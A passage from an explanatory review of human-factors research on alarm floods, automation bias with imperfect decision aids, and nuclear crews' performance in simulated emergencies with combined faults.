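| After something goes wrong | Under 10 is manageable, over 20 is hard to cope with | Under 10 in any ten minutes |

Engineers often count more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an alarm flood. This threshold had little experimental support when plants began to use it. The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant operators and automation vendors, commissioned experiments at Louisiana State University to test it.

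Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, ran the first experiment with 39 engineering and construction management student volunteers. They operated a simulated liquid pipeline in ten scenarios, at rates of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 alarms per ten minutes. Each student used one display that listed alarms by time and another that grouped them by priority. Response times were about the same at every rate up to 10 and significantly longer at 20. The 2015 journal version recommended no more than one alarm a minute.

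Uhack tested nothing between 10 and 20, so the breaking point could be anywhere in that range. Each scenario was also short, and a third of the alarms were high priority, far more than the standards recommend.

In *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, Buddaraju (2011) then tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. According to the conference paper on this experiment, the test consisted of six one-hour scenarios. This time only 5 percent of the alarms had high priority and 80 percent had low priority, in line with the standards. Response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms.

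According to Strobhar and Harvey, the operators spent an average of 19 seconds on each alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. At 30 alarms per ten minutes a new one arrives every 20 seconds, so a queue formed. If operators handle alarms one at a time and need 26 seconds for each, they can deal with:

600 / 26 ≈ 23 alarms in ten minutes

At the highest rate, 180 alarms arrived per hour and participants could handle about 138, which would leave a backlog of about 42 after an hour. They let the low-priority alarms wait and answered the high- and medium-priority ones about as quickly as before.

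This makes the thresholds look cautious, but only for people with nothing else to do. The operators did not have to run the rest of a plant, answer the phone or explain the situation to a supervisor. If other work took up half of an operator's time in an emergency, her limit would fall to about 11 or 12 alarms in ten minutes, close to the official threshold.

The share of high-priority alarms was also lower than in some real plants. Guy Hills, in a student thesis that compared plant alarm records with the standards, found that high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the recommended share. The recommended share is 5 percent, so these alarms made up 25 to 30 percent of the total, which is closer to what Uhack's students faced. When so many alarms are marked urgent, operators can't maintain their response to the urgent ones by neglecting the rest.

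Alarms can also arrive much faster in real floods than they did in these two experiments. Strobhar and Harvey cite a British government study in which 95 percent of the consoles had average monthly peaks of 31 to 50 alarms per ten minutes. The pipeline experiments also scored each alarm separately, while in a real flood dozens may come from the same fault. The operator then needs to find their common cause, and answering each alarm quickly may distract her from doing so.

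*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic test. In it, 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant during a cooling failure, which was followed by a flood of alarms. Only a worker outside the control room could repair the failure. Participants succeeded if, for 18 minutes, they kept the reactor from overheating or shutting down, regardless of how many alarms they answered.

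### Better displays and fewer alarms

Grouping alarms by priority clearly helped Uhack's students at 20 alarms per ten minutes. Buddaraju's operators were also a little faster with grouping, and 80 percent of them preferred it, but the difference in speed was not statistically significant. Grouping may have been less useful to them because they were experienced. They also saw few urgent alarms, about 1.5 per ten minutes at the highest rate, so there was less for a priority display to sort.

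In *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response*, Datta (2014) revised the grouped display and compared three versions with 31 participants at 10 and 20 alarms per ten minutes. Participants responded fastest with the revised version. Grouping alarms seems worthwhile, but the evidence that it helps professionals is weaker than the evidence that it helps students.

In Stanton and Baber's *Comparing Verbal Media for Alarm Handling*, people responded more slowly to spoken alarms than to written ones but handled the faults about equally well. Alarm response time is therefore a poor measure of whether someone solved the problem. Speech leaves the eyes free for other work, as in Wickens's model, but a listener has to wait for the end of a message and can't skim ahead to find the important one when many alarms arrive at once.

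Peter Bullemer and colleagues describe a much harder test in Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*. They recruited 45 console operators from four plants at the Sasol fuel complex in Secunda, South Africa, and showed them alarm floods that averaged 110 alarms per ten minutes. Only about 30 of these were distinct, and the rest were repeats. The operators had to say where the problem was, which alarms mattered and what was wrong with the plant.

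Three displays listed the alarms in different ways, and all three let operators show only the alarms from one area of the plant. Operators who did so recognised more of the underlying problems. The benefit was larger with a new display that laid out each area's alarms along a timeline than with the traditional list.

The researchers had taught everyone to select an area first. Many went back to their old habit of working through the full list, and some thought they were doing better that way because they did not know how many alarms they had missed. Their training had included no feedback on performance. A new display may therefore achieve little until operators can see how many alarms they miss with their old habits.

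Another approach is to remove most of the alarms. Ron Besuijen and colleagues, in Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021), tested this with 11 operators from a Canadian ethylene plant on a realistic simulator. In the simulation, a refrigeration compressor tripped. While the operator was isolating the plant, a valve she had tried to close stayed open, although her screen showed it as closed. This masked failure during another emergency makes the experiment unusually relevant to simultaneous failures.

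Each operator went through four versions, with about 250 alarms or about 5, each with and without an automatic sequence that carried out most of the shutdown. The journal article on the experiment (2022) lists a third alarm setting between these two. The researchers measured workload with the NASA-TLX and recorded how much material the plant burned off before the operator found the faulty valve.

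Operators reported much lower workload with 5 alarms than with 250. But the plant burned off about the same amount of material, so there is no sign that fewer alarms helped them find the valve sooner. Automating the shutdown reduced both workload and the amount burned. Fewer alarms may make an emergency more bearable without helping operators realize that the screen is wrong, which is what they needed to know here. Unlike a real crew, these operators also knew beforehand that some valve would fail, which gave them a reason to distrust the screen.

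### From students to licensed crews

Buddaraju tested professionals on the same simulator as the students, under some of the same conditions. At 10 alarms per ten minutes the two groups performed about equally well, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. Student experiments can therefore underestimate the alarm rate that professionals can handle, and tests at low alarm rates can fail to show any benefit of experience.

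Experiments on students are better evidence about basic limits on attention than about system-wide trust. Professionals also miss automation failures when they are busy, and nothing suggests that a licensed operator can watch more things at once. But much of the evidence on system-wide trust comes from people who were new to the equipment, and some comes from people who had only imagined using it. An operator who has worked with one unreliable gauge for ten years probably knows how much to trust the gauge next to it.

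Failures are also easier to notice in the laboratory. Participants expect something to go wrong during a one-hour session, and they have more reason to check an aid that is wrong 30 percent of the time than equipment that fails once in several years. Experiments may therefore underestimate how often real operators miss a failure, even where they also underestimate the operators' skill.

Most of these experiments test one person at a time. In a control room, a colleague might handle the second fault while the first operator continues her diagnosis, which would make cognitive lockup less dangerous, or both might become absorbed in the same fault. Experiments on individuals can't show which is more likely.

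Experiments with full crews are possible but small. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission worked with the Halden Reactor Project in Norway to improve the basis for its guidance on alarm systems. *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (O'Hara, Brown and colleagues, 2000) reports the resulting experiment, which varied how the system displayed alarms, how it filtered them and whether operators could still call up the filtered ones. Six two-person crews of professional operators each tried eight combinations in an easy and a difficult scenario, for a total of 96 runs. With only six crews, one unusually good or bad crew could noticeably change the averages.

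## Laboratory experiments on decision aids that err under time pressure

A decision aid can save an operator minutes or mislead her. People make mistakes without aids too, so the most useful experiments compare people who receive wrong advice with people who receive none.

### How often an aid has to be right

Suppose an operator working alone chooses the right response to 75 percent of failures. She then gets an aid that is right 90 percent of the time. She follows its advice 95 percent of the time when it is right and 60 percent of the time when it is wrong. To keep the sum simple, assume that she always chooses correctly when she rejects wrong advice and always errs when she rejects right advice. Her accuracy with the aid is:

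(0.90 × 0.95) + (0.10 × 0.40) = 0.855 + 0.04 = 0.895

That is 14.5 percentage points better than she does alone.

Now suppose she faces combinations of faults that the aid's designers never planned for, and the aid is right only 50 percent of the time. If she goes on following it as before, her accuracy is:

(0.50 × 0.95) + (0.50 × 0.40) = 0.475 + 0.20 = 0.675

She would do 7.5 points better without the aid. If she follows it at these rates, it has to be right about 64 percent of the time for her to do as well with it as without it.

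The assumption that the operator finds the right answer whenever she rejects wrong advice makes the aid look better than it should. Alone, she is right only 75 percent of the time. If she is right equally often after rejecting wrong advice, her accuracy falls to 88.5 percent with the good aid and 62.5 percent with the poor one. On the other hand, she may notice that the aid has become unreliable and follow it less.

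If unforeseen combinations make up 2 percent of all failures, the operator's overall accuracy is still about 89 percent. The aid would therefore look like a success, even though it made her handle the hardest emergencies worse.

### Students with and without a monitoring aid

In *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka compared 80 students working with or without a decision aid on a simple flight task. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while responding to 100 events on a map and a set of gauges. They had ten seconds to respond to an out-of-range gauge before it returned to normal. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

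| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Events missed, out of 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 (65%) | No instructions to follow |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped overall because it worked on 88 of the 100 events. On the other 12, the students who had it were right only about 47 percent of the time. If their accuracy on each kind of event had stayed the same, they would have done worse than the unaided group with an aid that worked on fewer than about 77 percent of events. The 77 percent figure is rough because Skitka counted any response to the six silent events as a success, even a wrong one.

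The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, thinking its instructions were right 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, even with accurate gauges in front of them.

Pressing buttons beside gauges is very different from flying an airliner, but pilots make the same kinds of error. Mosier, Skitka, Heers and a fourth colleague published an experiment in 1998 in which pilots in airline-type cockpits with computer screens could miss unannounced problems or follow false indications. Some pilots later "remembered" seeing expected cues that had never appeared. The experiment had no unaided group, so it is evidence that trained pilots make these errors but doesn't measure how many they would make without automation.

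### Ice on the wing or on the tail

Pilots who run into ice can have very little time to respond. Ice on the wings can make an aircraft stall, which means the wings stop producing enough lift. Ice can also stall the tailplane, the small wing at the back, which the pilots cannot see from the cockpit. Recovering from a tailplane stall takes roughly the opposite control movements to recovering from a wing stall, so a pilot who misdiagnoses the stall can make things much worse.

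Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two decision aids under simulated icing. Each of 27 commercial pilots flew 20 approaches to landing in a moving simulator that shook as an iced aircraft would. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing what to do.

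The displays were right 70 percent of the time. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who were developing the icing system, give the share of approaches that ended in a stall:

| | Stalls |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| Aid with accurate information | 18% |
| Aid with inaccurate information | 89% |

This harm is much larger than in Skitka's experiment. If the 70 percent reliability applied to these approaches, pilots with an aid stalled in about 39 percent of them (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), compared with 30 percent for pilots without one, so the aid would have done more harm than good overall. Bragg and colleagues do not separate the two displays in these figures, but Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did more harm with the command display, and also when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

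The aircraft's shaking contradicted the aid, so the pilots had a way to catch the error. But they had to interpret the shaking themselves while flying an approach, whereas the display showed an answer immediately.

Bragg and colleagues suggest a command display when pilots must act immediately, and a status display when they have more time or a wrong action would have severe consequences. This seems sensible, but it doesn't settle which display to use in the case they studied. A stall during an approach is both urgent and dangerous, so the advice supports both displays.

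### A bad route through the storms

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a slower problem, in which they had to compare plans for rerouting four flights around bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

Ten pilots sketched their own routes on a map, and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that kept within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem. All three groups had some computer help, so the experiment compares having route suggestions with having none.

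The suggestions helped on a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago. None of the pilots who received an automatic suggestion went south of a storm, but four of the ten who sketched their own routes did, and headwinds there added about eight minutes to their flights and increased fuel use by 3 percent. Three pilots in the sketching group had never looked at the winds.

On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer treated the weather forecast as certain and made a poor suggestion, an eastern route through a gap between two severe thunderstorms. The gap could have closed, because summer storms in Texas are unpredictable. One of the ten pilots who only sketched routes chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and four of the ten who received one automatically.

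The pattern looks worrying, but with groups this small, a gap at least as large as one in ten against four in ten would arise by chance about 30 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test). The experiment gives stronger evidence about how the pilots went wrong, because they thought aloud as they worked.

Nine of the ten participants in the automatic group worked out detailed alternatives to the computer's route, more than in either of the other groups. Several considered a western route, rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence on its last third, and returned to the computer's route by default. One later told the researchers that he would have preferred to go west.

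Drawing a route also changed what pilots looked at. On the first flight, pilots who sketched their own route had to choose each leg, so they zoomed in on the point where it passed close to a storm and thought about what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who were given a suggested route looked at the whole route on a national map and decided it was fine.

For this reason, Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly argue, in the context of computer aids in health care, that the term encourages people to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause of the errors.

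### The first wrong diagnosis after a perfect record

The icing displays failed often enough for pilots to learn to doubt them, but operators of more reliable aids may not see an error for months. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) simulated this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* by letting an aid work perfectly before it made its first mistake.

In one experiment, 56 engineering students were trained to look after the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When an alarm came on, a student had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair. A timer showed how long the fault had lasted. The students also had to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and answer a signal that appeared about twice a minute.

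Fourteen students worked without an aid. The others had an aid that diagnosed the fault, one that also listed the necessary actions, or one that carried out those actions once the student approved them. The researchers told the students with aids to check every diagnosis because the aid was not perfect.

While the aids were right, students who had them ordered the correct repair almost every time, compared with 91 percent for the unaided group. They were also faster and reported less workload. After 18 correct diagnoses in the experiment and more during practice, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 aided students followed it. Of the 14 unaided students who faced the same fault, 13 diagnosed it correctly.

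Of the 18 students who missed the error, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, so most of the group had not stopped checking. These 11 spent no longer than usual on each reading, while the students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis.

A second experiment, with 88 students, tested whether people were looking at the readings without taking them in. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven had accepted it, six of them without checking everything. The other five had checked everything, but four of them could not report the readings correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could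 not clearly explain why he had followed it.

This result matters to anyone who relies on a person to check a machine. A computer log would show that several of these students had done all the required checks.

The rate at which people follow wrong advice varies widely. It was 43 percent in Manzey's first experiment and 20 percent among students in the second experiment who had never seen the aid fail. Two earlier experiments with a similar task found rates of 21 and 75 percent. The 60 percent in the worked example is therefore possible but towards the high end.

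These students also faced only one fault at a time and had instruments that could show whether the aid was right. During a double failure, an operator who sees a reading that contradicts the aid could reasonably attribute it to the second fault. Checking the aid would then take longer, and she would have less time to do it.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) used another process-control simulation to compare wrong advice with missing advice. After several trials with perfect advice, one group suddenly received a wrong diagnosis and another received none. Missing advice slowed people down and made them somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more. Missing advice did more harm in Skitka's experiment than in this one because Skitka's aid also detected the events, so students who received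 no alert could easily assume that nothing had happened.

### Does it matter how much the aid does?

*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. On this view, the more an aid does, the more it helps when it is right and the more it hurts when it fails. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found this pattern overall in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

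The icing experiment fits this pattern, since a wrong command display did more harm than a wrong status display. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment on military command decisions that also fits, in which people given wrong advice did worst when the aid recommended one specific choice.

Manzey's own experiment fits less well. The wrong diagnosis misled 43 percent of the students whose aid only diagnosed, 50 percent of those whose aid also recommended actions and 36 percent of those whose aid carried the actions out. Each group had only 14 students, too few to rule out a moderate difference. But all three aids gave the same diagnosis, and a student who believed it had made the mistake before the aid did anything else.

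The most automated aid did have another drawback, which appeared when all the students went back to working alone at the end of the experiment. Those who had let the aid carry out repairs were slightly worse at controlling the oxygen by hand than they had been at the start, while the other two groups had improved. All three groups could still diagnose faults. This is a small version of the loss of skill through lack of practice that worried Bainbridge, though a few hours with an aid can't show the effect of years of use.

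An earlier experiment with the same kind of task surprisingly favoured more automation. One aid waited for a fixed time and then acted unless the person vetoed the action. People with this aid spent longer checking its diagnoses and coped better after it failed completely. But they could not finish sooner by agreeing quickly, so the enforced wait may have helped them more than the higher level of automation did.

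### Advice from machine-learning models

Most of the aids above followed scripts in which the researchers chose when the aid would be wrong. Machine-learning models make mistakes that nobody planned, and a person may have no accurate gauge to check the model against. Experience helps only partly, since radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when a decision-support system gives them a wrong recommendation.

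Few of these experiments varied the time pressure, so most can't show how much it contributed to the errors. Emely Rosbach and colleagues did vary it in an online experiment published in 2025. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without help from an AI system. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice also led them to abandon initially correct estimates at a rate of 7 percent.

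Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it seemed to make them worse, because the experts gave more weight to the wrong advice when hurried. This is some evidence against the idea that hurried people simply do whatever an AI tells them. However, it comes from one small experiment with static images, whereas an operator whose reactor is heating up has to keep watching the plant while weighing the advice.

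### Helping people catch wrong advice

Reminding people to check does not seem to help much. Skitka tested this in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some learned in training that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Neither the reminders nor a second crew member significantly reduced the errors. The second person also had a page of multiplication problems to solve, so the result for pairs may not apply to a colleague whose only job is to check.

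Teaching students how people tend to over-rely on aids worked better. These students followed an average of 2.6 of the 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after normal training, but they missed as many events as normally trained students when the aid was silent.

The most promising remedy in these experiments is to let people see the aid fail. In Manzey's second experiment, half the students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, 2 of these 44 students followed another wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44. The first group's trust in the aid slowly recovered as it diagnosed later faults correctly, but they still checked about 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent in the other group. Trainers could easily include such failures. It is unclear how long the effect lasts, because these students met the second error within a few hours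 of the first.

Making people accountable for the outcome is less promising. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Another approach is to ask for the person's own judgement first. Layton's experiment offers some support, because only one of the ten pilots who had to draw their own routes chose the dangerous gap. It also shows a drawback, since four of those ten missed the faster route on the Oakland flight. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed wrong AI advice less often if they had to decide for themselves first, wait for the advice or ask for it. People liked these designs less, and they still followed some of the wrong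 advice. The participants were also not under time pressure, whereas a pilot whose aircraft is about to stall can't spend ten seconds forming an independent opinion.

Explanations are quicker because they arrive with the advice. An aid that listed the readings behind its diagnosis could save an operator from searching through several screens. But in Buçinca's experiment, people who simply received explanations with the advice followed wrong advice more often than those who had to think first. Manzey's results suggest a possible reason. His students looked at the contradictory readings without taking them in, and they might have treated an explanation the same way.

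The last option is for the aid to display its confidence. Wickens and colleagues recommend this for uncertain situations, and Bragg and colleagues included a continuously updated reliability display in their design for the icing system. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter later tested the idea and found that pilots who saw the system's confidence change from moment to moment had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability.

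This works if the aid's confidence falls when its accuracy does, which is hard to guarantee for unforeseen faults. With the leaking gauge pipe, for example, two matching readings could make a diagnostic program more confident in its wrong diagnosis.

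## Nuclear simulator studies of crews facing combined malfunctions

Unlike most of the laboratory participants, nuclear control room operators work in trained crews and have detailed emergency operating procedures. They switch from one procedure to another depending on the instrument readings. Crews would have little need to understand what had happened if the procedures covered every combination of faults.

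Three studies used full-scope simulators to put professional crews through emergencies with extra faults. These simulators reproduce a whole control room and calculate how the plant responds to each action.

### Gaps in the procedures

In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) studied crews on the training simulators at two nuclear plants. Up to 11 crews from each plant faced two emergencies during their regular retraining, giving the researchers 38 runs to analyse. They videotaped the crews and used transcripts to work out what each crew thought was happening.

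In the first emergency, water from the reactor leaked into a connected system built for much lower pressure and broke it. In one version, the crew reached a step that required it to find and close off a leak but gave no directions for finding it. In the other version, the water leaked onward into a third system. There was a procedure for this kind of accident, but the links between procedures did not always lead crews to it, and it did not cover the leak into the third system.

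In the second emergency, the steam generators lost their water supply, so the plant could no longer get rid of heat in the normal way. A relief valve on the reactor was also leaking, and the procedures did not help the crews find the leak. The crews were cooling the plant at the time, which changed many of the same readings as the leak did. To detect the leak, they had to notice that the cooling explained only part of the change. Most crews made this judgement correctly, as the CES program did in its second run but not in its third.

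Crews went beyond the procedures. They used plant diagrams and alarm printouts to look for the leaks while continuing through the steps, because they thought it was urgent to reach the procedure for cooling and depressurising the plant. They also thought about where the procedures were leading, and some realised they were in a loop and found another route to the actions they needed.

The crews were less willing to use their own judgement about when to act. In one version of the second emergency, they could start a safety system that pumps extra water into the reactor. This would make up for the leaking valve but might delay restoring the heat sink. The only guidance was a caution allowing them to start the system if conditions "degraded", without defining how far. Most crews did not recognise that the decision was theirs, and few showed signs of weighing the drawbacks. Most let conditions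 worsen until they met a criterion with more explicit instructions.

I don't think timidity alone explains why the crews waited while the plant was losing water. An operator who has trained for years to act on exact numbers could easily read a vague caution as background information.

In each version of the emergencies, at least one crew had difficulty finding the source of the problem and dealing with it. Roth and colleagues put the share of crews at about 10 percent, which is roughly one crew per version, since each version was run fewer than ten times on average. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for one crew in ten is 0.3 to 45 percent. The study also had no easy version of either emergency, so it can't show how many of these crews would have struggled without the added faults.

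### The same emergency with and without extra faults

The Halden Reactor Project in Norway ran that comparison. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the overall results in 2014 in *The International HRA Empirical Study*. Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how likely operators are to fail at a task.

Fourteen crews of licensed operators, all from the same plant, spent three days each at Halden. Every crew faced two emergencies, each in a base scenario and a complex one with added malfunctions. The researchers ordered the scenarios to limit learning effects. They logged every action, filmed the crews and interviewed them after each run, and a former shift supervisor rated their performance from 1 to 5.

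The table gives the number of crews that failed each of the main tasks, which usually meant missing a time limit.

| Task | Base scenario | Complex scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate a burst steam generator tube | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Isolate a leaking valve that the panel showed as open | Not tested | 0 of 7 |
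| Isolate a leaking valve that the panel showed as closed | Not tested | 7 of 7 |
| Start emergency cooling after losing feedwater | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

### A burst tube hidden by a broken steam line

When a steam generator tube bursts, as in the CES runs, high-pressure water from the reactor pours into the steam side. The crew must identify which of the plant's three steam generators is leaking and close the valves around it. The crew then cools the reactor and lowers its pressure until the pressures on the two sides are equal and the leak stops. If this takes too long, the steam generator can overfill and a relief valve can open, releasing radioactivity.

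In the base scenario, radiation alarms came on almost immediately. In the complex scenario, a main steam line broke at nearly the same time as the tube. The reactor shut down and the steam lines closed automatically, as they should after a steam-line break. The researchers also disabled the remaining radiation indications, so the crew saw clear signs of a steam-line break without the usual sign of a burst tube.

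One crew missed the 20-minute limit for isolating the leak in the base scenario. Seven missed the 25-minute limit in the complex one, although all seven eventually found and isolated the leak. The average isolation time rose from about 16 to 27 minutes, and the slowest crew took 45.

These counts depend heavily on the time limits. Bye, Lois and colleagues (2011), in *International HRA Empirical Study*, an earlier report on the same experiment, list every crew's times. With a 25-minute limit in both scenarios, the number of late crews would be 0 and 7. With a 20-minute limit it would be 2 and 13. (The researchers excused one of the two late crews in the base scenario because it had correctly begun with a procedure for small leaks.)

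The times are better evidence. All 14 crews took longer in the complex scenario. If the extra faults made no difference and each crew were equally likely to be faster in either scenario, this would happen in about one in 16,000 experiments.

The procedures contributed to the delay because they relied on the missing clue. At one step, crews checked for radiation as a sign of a burst tube, found none and moved on. Some had already noticed that one steam generator was filling faster than the others, but they continued because the readings satisfied the check.

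At a later step, crews had to keep the water levels between 10 and 50 percent, and those whose levels were already in that range carried on. Crews also split the work, with one operator checking the levels while another kept reading the procedure, so the first had to interrupt to report anything odd. Only two crews switched to the burst-tube procedure around this point, and they did so from their own knowledge. Most of the others also found the rupture by working out why one level was rising.

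Earlier crews who faced a rupture without a radiation alarm were also slow. The Halden crews' delay shows how much crews normally rely on that alarm, though the steam-line break also plausibly explained much of what the Halden crews saw.

Despite the extra faults, crews cooled the reactor faster in the complex scenario, averaging under seven minutes compared with about eight and a half in the base scenario. In the base scenario, crews could cool the reactor by releasing steam through large dump valves, and the procedure told them to do so at maximum. Four crews who did this triggered an automatic protection system that closed the steam lines, and three of them lost time working out what had happened. In the complex scenario the steam lines were already closed, so no crew could make this mistake.

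### A leaking valve that looked closed

Later in the complex scenario, crews opened a relief valve to lower the reactor's pressure and then tried to close it, but it stayed slightly open, with about 6 percent of its full flow. The indicator showed the valve as open for half the crews and as closed for the other half. To succeed, a crew had to order a backup valve closed within five minutes.

All seven crews with the correct indicator succeeded, in an average of 50 seconds, while all seven with the false indicator failed. Seven failures spread at random among the 14 crews would all fall in one group about once in 1,700 times. Every crew faced the same fault, so this is unusually clear evidence that the indicator caused the difference in outcomes. A relief valve that stuck open while the panel suggested it had closed also contributed to the Three Mile Island accident.

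I hesitate to call these failures errors, though. Pumps were still replacing the water lost through the leak, so for most crews the pressure stayed steady or rose slightly during the five minutes. This is the kind of compensation Bainbridge warned about. Crews could have found a clue in the tank that collects water from the valve, but they had no obvious reason to look there, and the researchers thought it very unlikely that anyone would check it within the time allowed.

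The crews' later actions are more informative. One crew ordered the backup valve closed after almost six minutes, and three did so after 18 to 33 minutes. The other three never gave the order, but two of them recognised fairly early that the reactor was losing water and decided to move to the appropriate procedure. The third never understood that it had a problem with the valve.

### Two wrong gauges out of three

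In the second emergency, the steam generators lost their water supply, called feedwater. The water left in them keeps cooling the reactor by boiling, until none remains. Crews first try to restore the supply. If they can't, they have to start "bleed and feed", in which pumps force cold water into the reactor while relief valves let hot water out.

Under the procedure, a crew starts bleed and feed when the level falls below 12 percent in two of the three steam generators or when the reactor's pressure gets too high. In the base scenario, all ten crews did this before the steam generators ran dry. (Simulator problems left the researchers with usable data from only ten of the 14 crews.)

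The complex scenario added two problems. First, a pump that could refill the steam generators was still running, so the procedure directed crews to lower their pressure until the pump could push water in. Such pumps normally deliver about 40 bar, and the procedure set a target below 35 bar. This pump was faulty and delivered only about 26 bar, so the steam generators ran dry before any crew could restore the flow.

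Second, one level gauge read 14 percentage points too high, and another stuck at 16 percent. A crew that took the readings literally would keep waiting, because a second gauge would never read below 12 percent. Requiring two low readings normally protects against one bad gauge, but here two gauges were bad, and the one good gauge could not meet the requirement alone.

Seven of the ten crews started bleed and feed too late. NRC describes five ways in which crews handled the false readings:

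| What the crew did | Number of crews | When it started bleed and feed |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that the gauges were wrong | 1 | With the level at 3 percent |
| Raised the reactor's pressure unintentionally and met the other criterion | 2 | With the level at 12 and 18 percent |
| Suspected the gauges but kept trying to restore the water supply | 2 | 4 and 7 minutes after the water ran out |
| Looked at current readings without displaying trends, and missed the fault | 3 | 6, 9 and 17 minutes after |
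| Displayed the trends but still missed the fault | 2 | 15 and 24 minutes after |

Only one of the three successful crews succeeded because it understood what was wrong. Its reactor operator noticed the odd level readings, concluded that the real levels were below 12 percent and persuaded the supervisor to act. The crew had also been slow to lower the steam generators' pressure, which made the water last longer. The expert gave the crew 1 out of 5, the lowest possible rating, because it waited too long to act after identifying the faulty gauges.

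Of the other two successful crews, one could not lower the steam generators' pressure properly, so the reactor's pressure rose. It received a rating of 2. The other was unsure which procedure to use and started the safety pumps by hand to get the plant into a more controlled state. This was outside the procedure, but the expert gave it a 4 because it increased the safety margin. Most of Roth's crews had not realised they could make a similar decision.

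The two crews that suspected the gauges came closest to cognitive lockup, since they had noticed the second problem but kept working on the first. In Kerstholt's ship experiment, participants did this on their own, whereas at Halden the procedure had directed the crews to restore the water. These crews needed a reason to give up on the pump. A prompt to check the levels would probably not have been enough, because they already doubted the readings.

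Trend displays gave crews a reason to doubt the level reading, because a level that suddenly stops falling while nothing is refilling the steam generator can't be right. But the two crews that displayed trends without noticing this started later than most crews that never displayed them. With only two crews, this could easily be chance, but it fits Manzey's finding that people can look at a contradictory reading without taking it in.

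The experiment can't show whether the weak pump or the false gauges did more harm, because every crew in the complex scenario had both. The task was also unfamiliar, since these crews train for a total loss of feedwater only once every six years, normally with working gauges.

### Working as a crew

Experiments on individuals did not show whether a colleague would catch the second fault or also become absorbed in the first. Both happened at Halden. In the crew that recognised that the gauges were wrong, one operator saw the problem and convinced the supervisor. In another crew, the operators suspected the gauges but the supervisor disagreed, and the crew started bleed and feed seven minutes after the water had run out.

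Some supervisors became so involved in details that they lost track of the overall situation. One was busy correcting the reactor operator's mistakes in reading the procedure. Another crew, which was supposed to be lowering the reactor's pressure, met for five minutes about a minor pump problem without discussing the valve that would have finished lowering it, and missed the 15-minute limit. More people therefore help only if one of them keeps watching the whole plant and the others report what they find to that person.

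### Following the words or the purpose

The Halden crews knew their well-tested procedures well, but Bye and colleagues found eight features that caused trouble when the plant behaved unusually. One was that readings can satisfy a step even when the step hasn't achieved its purpose, as with the radiation check. Another was that crews have to judge trends for themselves. After closing the leaking relief valve, they were supposed to check that reactor pressure was rising. It was almost flat, but they attributed this to the cooling and moved on.

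The procedure's layout also affected how crews performed. It had two nearly identical steps for lowering the pressure, one using a spray and the other using the relief valve. Only the relief valve step led to the check for a leaking valve. Several crews opened the valve while still on the spray step, and two of the seven crews with the false indicator skipped the check. Crews also overlooked notes, warnings and a reference page of conditions they were meant to keep in mind throughout.

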